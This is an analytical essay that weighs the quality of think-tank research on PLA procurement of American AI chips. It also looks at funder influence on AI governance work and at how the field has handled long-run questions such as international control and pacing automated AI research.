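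RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, sets standards for engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies them at the start of a project, during it and once the text is finished. A journal's reviewers usually see a study when it is too late to collect different data, so the early checks are a strength. But RAND wants research to be timely and actionable as well as rigorous, and the standards don't specify which should take priority when these aims conflict. An outsider also can't tell whether a manager may overrule a reviewer. RAND gave no specific reason when it withdrew its 2025 study of the US-China rivalry, whereas a journal normally explains a retraction.

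On Think Tanks, a website about how such organisations work, describes a more explicit model that mature American think tanks usually follow. The rules require written reviews and specify who chooses the reviewers. Reviewers usually check, among other things, whether the product matches what the contract or grant required. No journal reviewer would check this, and it makes the funder's wishes a formal part of the review.

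CSET is fairly open about who checks its work. In its 2025 study of the Chinese military's AI suppliers, it names the fact-checker and thanks seven people for feedback, along with two named reviewers and one anonymous reviewer. One of the named reviewers, Tai Ming Cheung, wrote a book on China's security state that the study cites. Readers can judge from this whether the reviewers knew the subject, but not whether they agreed with the conclusions.

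arXiv's moderators check that a paper is suitable for the site, not that it is correct. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced a stricter practice for two kinds of computer science paper, in *Attention Authors* (2025). Review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can submit them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that volunteer moderators were struggling with a flood of these papers, many of them written with AI, and that authors must now send proof of acceptance.

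The change affects AI governance because a lot of strategic writing consists of position papers. Someone with a new argument about international control of AI can no longer post it in arXiv's computer science section and collect comments while a journal considers it, although a paper with new experimental results still needs only moderation. They will probably publish the argument on their own website or through their think tank instead, where it may be checked less than before.

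### What CSET's reviewers missed

CSET's 2025 study draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It says the number of notices the PLA published between May and December rose 16%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The increase is 20%, a small mistake that any reader can find. Three reviewers and a fact-checker missed it, and journal reviewers might have missed it too.

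A more important problem is that the notices for January to April 2023 are incomplete, so CSET says it can't draw definitive conclusions about the overall trend. Yet it concludes on the next page that the PLA "significantly expanded its procurement" between January 2023 and December 2024. The May to December figures support a claim of some growth, but only in the notices the PLA chose to publish.

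The study's main finding also depends on how CSET defines a "nontraditional vendor". Close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were in this group, which suggests that the PLA is finding suppliers outside the old state-owned defence industry. CSET counts a company as nontraditional if it does not report state ownership on its own website or in business records, so a firm that hides its government shareholders would qualify. CSET admits that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the finding is better evidence that the PLA has new suppliers than that those suppliers are private.

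Readers can make these criticisms because CSET published its definitions and keyword lists. The lists show, for example, that the word "server" or "data" in a project title counted towards an AI-related classification. An OpenAI model then judged each notice separately, and a person decided the cases where the model and the keywords disagreed. If both made the same mistake, it could have gone unnoticed. CSET checked a subset by hand and calls the method accurate, but its description of the method gives no error rate.

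Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests list what units wanted to buy, including tools to track American ships, generate deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, so the authors think the PLA was mostly experimenting.

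This study is much harder to check. The requests are no longer online, and CSET decided not to cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers with questions have to contact the authors. The authors also sensibly did not count requests by technology or task, because many were too vague to classify. Without those counts, however, readers can't check the reported "emphasis" on countering American strengths.

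### What other groups found

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, worked with the New York Times on an earlier search for restricted chips. In August 2024 C4ADS announced that it had reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of Nvidia chips that the United States had restricted in October 2022. Some were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for supporting military modernisation. Others were large universities and laboratories, so the result is not only about the military.

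On 1 June 2026 the data company WireScreen released *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, a study of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. According to the study, more than 540 of the records name a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70 and the H100 in 58. WireScreen also counted 374 suppliers, from listed companies to firms with one employee.

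The three groups agree that military units or institutions close to them kept looking for American chips after the 2022 controls, and that the buyers often went through companies with no obvious connection to the defence industry. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that one team misread a few tenders. Baptista (2026) reported a similar case from October 2026 in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

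But the studies are not independent. CSET and WireScreen both used public Chinese procurement records that cover 2023 and 2024, and some of the notices are probably the same. Suppose four studies each have the same typical error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If someone averages the four results, the typical error is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/4)

times that of a single study. With fully independent studies, ρ is 0 and the error halves. If ρ is 0.8 because the studies rely on the same kind of record, the error falls by only 8%. A fifth search of the same notices would therefore add little.

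Some apparent confirmations may not be new evidence. In July 2026 The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reported that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply blacklisted or military-linked organisations. Its reporters used WireScreen's database, so any gaps in the database would affect both studies. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that a congressional commission had also concluded in November that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips. That conclusion adds support only to the extent that the commission used other evidence.

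### A tender is not a delivery

These procurement records, like those behind *Silicon Twist*, don't prove that any chip reached a military unit. A supplier that won a contract may have failed to find the chip, substituted another or never delivered anything.

The people who publish the studies know this, but their headlines often suggest otherwise. WireScreen described the PLA as "acquiring" the chips in the title of its press release. In The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, says the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA, though the same article notes that the records do not document final delivery. CSET's McFaul and Bresnick were not much more careful two months earlier, when they put their examples of chip requests under a heading that said the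 PLA "is acquiring" American chips.

A count of tenders can also include two or three records for one unmet need. Costello told The New York Times that the Jiangnan Institute, a military computing centre, failed to complete some purchases after the controls and had to list them again in another form. If the controls made relisting more common, the number of records could rise because the controls were working. WireScreen lists failed tenders and supplier shortages among its findings, so 177 records for the A100 do not necessarily mean 177 successful purchases.

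The largest contract in WireScreen's announcement shows how much a summary can leave out. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution on the Entity List since 2015, awarded about $55 million for a computing cluster with 474 nodes, but the announcement doesn't specify which chips the nodes contain.

Shipping records are a useful check because they come from a different source. In its 2024 investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and sent similar equipment to Beijing. C4ADS (2026) later identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These records are good evidence that chips entered China, but they do not show who used the chips. Even if a military unit's tender is consistent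 with a shipment to Beijing, the chip in that shipment might have gone to an internet company.

The public records also cover only a small part of the trade. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months from July 2025. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. The two figures cover different years and buyers, but the gap is far too large for anyone to estimate the whole trade from the 56 chips.

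### What Nvidia disputes

Nvidia mainly disputes the importance of the tenders, not their existence. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on a few dozen second-hand chips, and that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs. Nvidia also argues, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, that advanced AI systems usually run on at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents mention.

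Nvidia is right that the tenders do not show dependence. To say that the PLA relies on American chips, a researcher would need to know how many chips it uses and what share are American. None of these studies gives either number. McFaul and Bresnick also found many tenders that required Chinese technology.

However, the comparison with 100,000-chip systems is misleading. Companies need chips on that scale to train and run the largest commercial models, but a military unit can do harm with a few servers, even if they make little difference to the overall balance of military power. In January 2024, for example, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for four servers with A100 chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking tool.

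Nvidia also says that companies can join its partner network without receiving any products from it. One of the partners in The Wire China's study, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts involved Nvidia chips. An Nvidia partner can also sell ordinary computers, so its presence on a list of suppliers does not show that it supplied Nvidia chips. Even a tender that names Nvidia does not necessarily breach the controls, because CSET estimated in 2023 that Nvidia could sell at least 27 of its products in China without a licence.

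Nvidia earns money from sales to China, so it has an obvious interest in playing down the findings. WireScreen has the opposite interest, because it sells data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses, including flags for companies on American blacklists, and customers have more reason to buy the data if hidden military buyers seem common. Its counts may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want to see the records. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) summarises the findings on a public page, but readers have to request access to the full study.

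WireScreen briefed administration officials and congressional staff in the week before it released the study. CSET's 2025 work also reached the press and Congress quickly. The Wall Street Journal covered it as an exclusive, the chairman of the House China committee took part in a conference about it, and CSET says it informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Policymakers can therefore hear a finding before any rival researchers have tested it.

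### What open data can and cannot replace

Open documents are better than peer review for checking simple claims that something exists or that someone published it. If a think tank claims that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips, the best check is a copy of the tender. Any reader of Chinese can use it to confirm the claim in a few minutes, while journal reviewers would probably not have looked at it.

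To check the counts, another team would have to get the whole collection of documents, apply the published rules and compare its results. It could then report how often two people classified the same notice differently, and whether dropping a doubtful keyword changed the trend. CSET's appendix makes part of this possible for the 2025 study. The missing citations in the 2026 study make such a check impossible unless the authors share their files privately. Their caution is reasonable, since publicity might lead the PLA to hide future tenders, but they could let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample and publish the error rate.

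Open data are much less useful for establishing cause and effect. Probasco and colleagues say that relaxing export controls will make it easier for the PLA to develop AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The claim is plausible, and their documents show demand for American chips, but not how much faster the PLA would progress with more of them or how soon Chinese chips would fill the gap. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the PLA successfully adopted any of the systems it requested. A good journal reviewer would ask for a comparison, such as between projects that obtained American chips and similar ones that had to use Huawei's.

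Costello's claim that the controls caused "friction" has the same problem. Failed tenders after 2022 are consistent with it, but some tenders fail without any controls. Comparing failure rates before and after each new rule, for both restricted chips and ordinary equipment, would help test the claim.

Neither data nor peer review can settle a recommendation that depends on values. Procurement notices, for example, can't show how much commercial loss a given military risk justifies. In 2022 *Silicon Twist* warned that an embargo on AI chips could be counterproductive for American interests, while CSET's 2026 study stresses the danger of relaxing controls. Both positions may be reasonable, since the controls and the technology had changed in between.

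Repetition also doesn't correct for unpublished studies. A team that searched thousands of tenders and found few American chips would have struggled to interest a newspaper. C4ADS says it wants to "undermine China's access" to technology for mass surveillance, and WireScreen sells tools for finding suspicious companies. Several groups with similar incentives may all publish the striking cases. A journal that agreed to publish a study before seeing the results could reduce this bias, but ordinary peer review would not.

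### Whether one main funder biases the research

A funder can have a similar effect on a whole field. In late 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy funded AI fellows in congressional offices, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and work on AI at RAND. Critics he cited feared that this funding drew Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

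Open Philanthropy has answered this kind of criticism by saying that its grantees often disagree with it and with one another. It says it has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk. Murdick said the funder had no editorial control at CSET. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes how RAND trains staff, screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who paid for published research.

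These replies deal well with the worry that a donor might rewrite a conclusion. They are weaker on the choice of topics, because a donor can shape a field just by paying for some projects and not others. Peer reviewers would not notice this, since they see only finished papers. Disclosure lets readers see who paid for a study, but not which proposals failed to get money. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that its largest donor, Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. That example concerns advocacy, not research, but it shows that a donor's preferences can leave gaps.

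The purchasing studies do not fit the simplest version of the charge, that the funder dictated CSET's agenda. Open Philanthropy feared in 2019 that officials cared too much about technological superiority, yet some of CSET's most prominent recent work is about military competition with China. If Open Philanthropy had set the agenda, CSET would probably have published more on AI accidents and less on Chinese tenders. Demand from Congress and the Pentagon seems to have influenced this work more. But this is only one line of research, and a donor who worries about catastrophe might also welcome evidence for controls on advanced chips.

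CSET has tried to depend less on one donor. In its *2023 Annual Report*, Murdick promised to diversify its funding in 2024. Google's charitable arm now pays for Project ATLAS, and the National Science Foundation, a government agency, supported a workshop on open science. But Google develops AI and the government is CSET's main audience, so each has its own interest. Readers could judge the effect of these interests more easily if CSET published a list of the projects it considered and dropped, with the reason for each.

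## Whether long-run strategic questions were neglected

Dafoe's 2018 agenda included two questions that few officials ask: whether a close race in AI is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and how much power an international AI body should have. People published a good deal on both between 2019 and 2026, although such questions could easily go unanswered if think tanks mostly follow officials' demand and donors pay them to do so. For most of that time they published this work outside Washington, and specialists still disagree about the answers.

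### The survey of 107 specialists

Almost four years after its first grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy was still unsure which policies to support, and it commissioned a survey to help. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities sent the questions to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* lists what it asked about:

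- the respondent's "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI with good long-term results
- how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals
- other intermediate goals they would suggest
- how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was
- when they expected transformative AI

In the survey, "reduce existential AI accident risk" was too broad to count as an intermediate goal, and a single project was too narrow. Its example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

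The public post describes the survey but leaves out the ratings, so it doesn't show which goals specialists liked or where they disagreed most. Readers at first had to request access to a folder with a summary, and Rethink Priorities approved every request, usually within a day. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but readers still have to follow a policy on what they may share. The rules may be sensible, but they make the results harder to debate in public, a problem Muehlhauser's private strategy memos already had.

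The ratings are also uncertain because more than half of the people invited didn't answer. Suppose 80% of respondents, or about 86 people, supported a goal. Support among everyone invited could then be as low as 38%, if all those who didn't answer opposed the goal, or as high as 91%, if they all supported it. The true figure would probably be much closer to 80%, but a funder should not treat a small difference between two goals as meaningful. Even a perfect survey would measure only what specialists believe, which is a poor substitute for evidence that a goal would reduce the danger.

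The survey's design still suggests a lack of strategic clarity, since a funder with a short list of goals it trusted would hardly have needed opinions on 53. The list also dated quickly. The survey closed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rethink Priorities later warned that readers might notice odd omissions, since ChatGPT and later events had opened new opportunities for policy. Two training programmes used the report anyway, as an overview for people entering the field.

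Specialists agreed much more readily about what an individual company should do. In May 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI published a survey of 51 experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that a majority supported 49 of 50 safety practices for AGI companies. The practices included risk assessments before release, outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. The most disputed practice was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which about 16% opposed. An expert can easily support audits without knowing whether AI progress should be faster or slower, but a view on sudden jumps depends partly on that question.

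Later work suggests the disagreement has lasted. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, argued that AI governance still lacked the clarity to choose between intermediate options because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods gave reliable predictions. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine competing plans for surviving the arrival of powerful AI. The plans differ over how far governments should be involved, whether to concentrate AI development in one place, and how the great powers should relate to each other.

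Delaney and colleagues then check which policies are good under several plans at once. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. A bigger American lead over China looks less valuable under plans that try to keep a balance of power. This is more useful than a ranking of opinions because a reader can see which assumption a policy depends on.

### A map of the field in 2023

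A survey can show that specialists lack answers, but not whether anyone was researching the questions. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is the best guide to what they were publishing. It sorts research into work that clarifies the problem, identifies what governments and companies could do about it, or recommends particular policies.

Maas writes that most of the field's work was strategic research, which aimed to reduce uncertainty about basic features of the problem, such as how fast AI will advance, who will build it and when rules would work. He found less organised writing on concrete proposals. A critic of the move to Washington would expect almost the opposite, and the finding supports Green-Lowe's complaint that few people were drafting policies.

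The map is incomplete, however. Maas estimates that he captured at best about 70% of the work on many questions, partly because a significant amount of it was unpublished. He also counted any research that helped with the problem, even if the people who did it had never thought about advanced AI, so a long bibliography can include plenty of history and economics that only a specialist would connect to Dafoe's questions. Nor does a large number of papers mean that the questions were answered. Muehlhauser thought in 2021 that the choice of goals depended on many factors, and that researchers had studied only a few of them in depth.

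### International control of AI

Five years after Dafoe outlined his four kinds of international body, policymakers still had little to read about them. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI policy ideas*, a reading list last updated in July 2023, includes dozens of proposals, mostly for domestic policy. A footnote says that international agreements "seem particularly important and neglected".

The footnote cites one directly relevant source, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker of lessons from nuclear arms control for AI treaties. It also cites another researcher, Oliver Guest, who knew of no outstanding sources but suggested CSET's work on military AI and international security and CNAS's work on arms control for military AI. So Washington think tanks had written about agreements between rivals, but mainly about weapons, and an agreement on autonomous drones would not stop a company from training a dangerous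 model.

Stein-Perlman's list includes a 2018 proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI and a 2022 proposal for a global regulator. It is only one person's selection, and he admits that he hadn't read everything on it. His judgement is still good evidence of neglect, since he was looking for this kind of work.

The gap had narrowed by 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews existing ideas and proposes a treaty that would apply above a set threshold of computing power. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is close to Dafoe's third kind of body, which can enforce rules itself, but with a definite trigger and a list of things to inspect. The main difficulty is still persuading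 a great power to obey an order to pause development.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) addresses a narrower problem and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. The comparison is encouraging because the two countries were still rivals at the time. But an AI training run gives outsiders much less to measure than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground.

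Foreign policy experts have since begun to take the subject seriously, though without much hope. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them how countries would govern advanced AI by 2035. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, despite the two countries' poor relations.

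Some practical work on chips is also relevant to long-run strategic questions. CSET's *CyberAI* research page includes an interview about a study of methods for checking where an AI chip is. CSET wanted to know how well these methods could improve the enforcement of export controls. Inspectors under a treaty with a computing threshold would also need to know where the chips were, so the study could help them too, although its readers in the Commerce Department never had that use in mind.

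### Racing between countries and companies

People in Washington wrote a great deal about competition with China, but most of it was about who was ahead and how the United States could stay ahead. CSET called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Dafoe had instead wanted to know when a race becomes dangerous and how to make it less so.

Researchers did some of that work elsewhere. Stein-Perlman's list includes a 2021 paper by Hua and Belfield on how AI developers could cooperate without breaking competition law. Two companies that agreed to delay a risky model, for example, might be sued for acting as a cartel. This is a long-run question that a competition lawyer can answer, and a Washington think tank could easily have taken it on.

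By late 2025 people closer to policy were questioning the race itself. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania conference report, records that participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined. They thought nobody had made clear how long it would last, how to measure it or what winning would achieve.

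CSET made a similar point in September 2026, when Andrew Lohn published *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*. As CSET summarises it, Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. A country also needs a theory of how AI will lead to profits or military victory, or it may end up with impressive technology and little else. This challenges the assumption behind many briefs. Dafoe, however, was more worried that everyone might lose than that the winner might gain nothing.

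Open Philanthropy, the main funder, thought in 2019 that officials cared too much about technological superiority. In a later essay for the organisation, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that it is "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI". The two views are compatible, since a country can want a lead without pursuing it recklessly. But the essay has only one sentence on this advantage, and Delaney and colleagues show that its importance depends on which strategic plan is right.

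### Forecasting

Researchers did not neglect forecasting. Maas's review lists a wide range of methods, including expert surveys, prediction platforms, long-run economic history and estimates of how much computing power an AI system would need. Staff at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had done some of the best-known work by 2021.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports one of the larger surveys, which combined researchers' answers into a single forecast that human-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2059. A similar survey in 2016 had produced a forecast of 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, but 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 25% gave zero.

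The 2059 forecast now looks far too late. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which Berger and Oehlsen say felt very bold at the time. When they wrote their essay, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI around June 2033. Experts in machine learning are not necessarily good at predicting when it will change the world, so even many forecasts gave little clarity about timing.

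Some of this work did address Dafoe's question about the order in which AI abilities would arrive. In August 2024, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024) reported Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers about which parts of their jobs AI could take over. The researchers thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected coding to be automated first. Most also predicted that an AI system able to solve existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI research. That prediction gives officials an early sign to watch for, which is much more helpful to them than a date.

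### What CSET was studying in 2025

CSET's annual report for 2025 makes it possible to check how much of one centre's research came near the 2018 agenda. The last column is a rough judgement:

| Research team | Main work in 2025 | Link to Dafoe's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Chinese military contracts, space, trends in international AI cooperation | Some, on cooperation |
| CyberAI | Cybersecurity, open models, how fast foreign developers are catching up | Some, on the size of the American lead |
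| Biotech | Biosecurity, the benefits of government health research | Little |
| Data | Map of Science, Supply Chain Explorer, a tool on AI and cyber workers | Indirect, through chips |
| Governance | New AI laws, harms from AI, a way to compare proposals for governing the most advanced AI | Direct |
| Workforce | AI's effect on jobs, recruitment of technical staff | Little |
| Peer Watch | China's attempts to acquire foreign technology and to build AGI by several routes | Direct, on who is racing towards what |

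This programme is broader than its critics might expect, and the work on China's routes to AGI is plainly about the long run. But the report describes no team as working mainly on how to control AI internationally or how to slow a race. It also gives no breakdown of staff time or spending, so a team whose work is directly linked to long-run questions may have spent most of the year on something else. After a strategic review, Toner set four priorities for 2026. She wanted to expand work on the one closest to Dafoe's concerns, the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

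CSET's older work on chips, which Muehlhauser had found very informative, is some of the best evidence that long-run strategic questions were not neglected. The treaty proposed in 2025 relies on counting computing power, which is practical only because a small number of companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Khan's study was useful both to people who wanted to restrict China and to people who wanted an agreement with it. Muehlhauser said, though, that recent research had added only small amounts of strategic clarity.

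### The workshop on AI that does AI research

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research, the clearest case of a Washington think tank raising a long-run question before officials did. Dafoe's 2018 scenario had already included this possibility. In a letter in the annual report, Toner wrote that AI insiders were increasingly discussing the subject, but that it was largely absent from policy conversations.

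The workshop brought together people who disagreed strongly. According to CSET, some observers think AI systems will soon do all the work of AI research, sharply accelerating progress and making the results harder to understand and control. Others see these systems as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use. CSET says the group found some unexpected areas of agreement, identified its real disagreements, and worked out what further data would help.

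Toner and colleagues, including some from outside CSET, published the findings in January 2026. One of the outside colleagues, Peter Wildeford, also helped write the report on nine strategic plans. The format suited the subject because in a short brief the group would have had to choose one side, and publishing through an academic conference might have taken another year.

Still, the workshop is weaker evidence against neglect than it seems. In the remark about policy conversations, Toner admitted that Washington had mostly ignored the question for CSET's first six years. Owen had published his interviews eleven months before the workshop met. CSET deserves credit for bringing the subject to policymakers early enough for the debate of 2026, but before that, researchers elsewhere had kept the work going.

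### Where the pacing proposals came from

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, was a test of whether the earlier research was any use. According to Fist and colleagues, it made three claims, and each of them resembles something in the 2018 agenda:

| Claim in the letter | Related question from 2018 | Earlier public work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are close to fully automating AI research | How suddenly will new abilities arrive, and in what order? | Owen's interviews; CSET's workshop |
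| Automating it would pose serious risks | What happens when one developer gets far ahead? | CSET's workshop |
| Governments should build the option to pace it | Would great powers accept international control? | The 2025 treaty proposal; Baker's study of nuclear verification |

The resemblance does not prove that the employees had read any of this. Many of them could see automation in their own offices, and they may have learned more from that than from any report. Company staff would also have been an obvious source for Owen and CSET, so either group could have influenced the other.

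The link is much firmer for the policy response. The July letter asked for the ability to slow down, and IFP, the Institute for Progress, answered nine days later with its 23 recommendations. Fist and colleagues say that their proposals on transparency build on the findings of CSET and another group, the Elasticity Institute. They want more public information on five subjects:

- the science of AI progress in general
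- how well AI can do particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
- how companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave

Within about a year, a closed workshop on a speculative subject had contributed to specific recommendations. Khan, a lead author on both reports, probably brought some of the knowledge from one to the other.

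The recommendations are less developed on international control. The last one is for countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines for managing automated research and on technical means to verify what others are doing. That would be useful preparation, but it most resembles the weakest of Dafoe's four bodies, which only sets standards. Eight years after his agenda, a government that wanted to control the pace of AI jointly with China would still have had to work out much of the agreement while negotiating it.

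Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had already supported risk assessments and outside audits, and the 2025 treaty proposal included a power to pause development, so it would be hard to trace his version to any one paper.

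Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The effect of this wait depends on how much AI speeds up research, which researchers have not settled. If automated research moves k times as fast as research by people alone, a wait of d days holds back roughly k × d days of ordinary progress. At four times the speed, a 90-day wait holds back almost a year's worth of progress, but safety researchers who can't use the new model still have only three months to prepare. A legislator choosing the length of the wait would want a good estimate of k, but the experts at CSET's workshop had disagreed about whether AI would speed up research dramatically at all.
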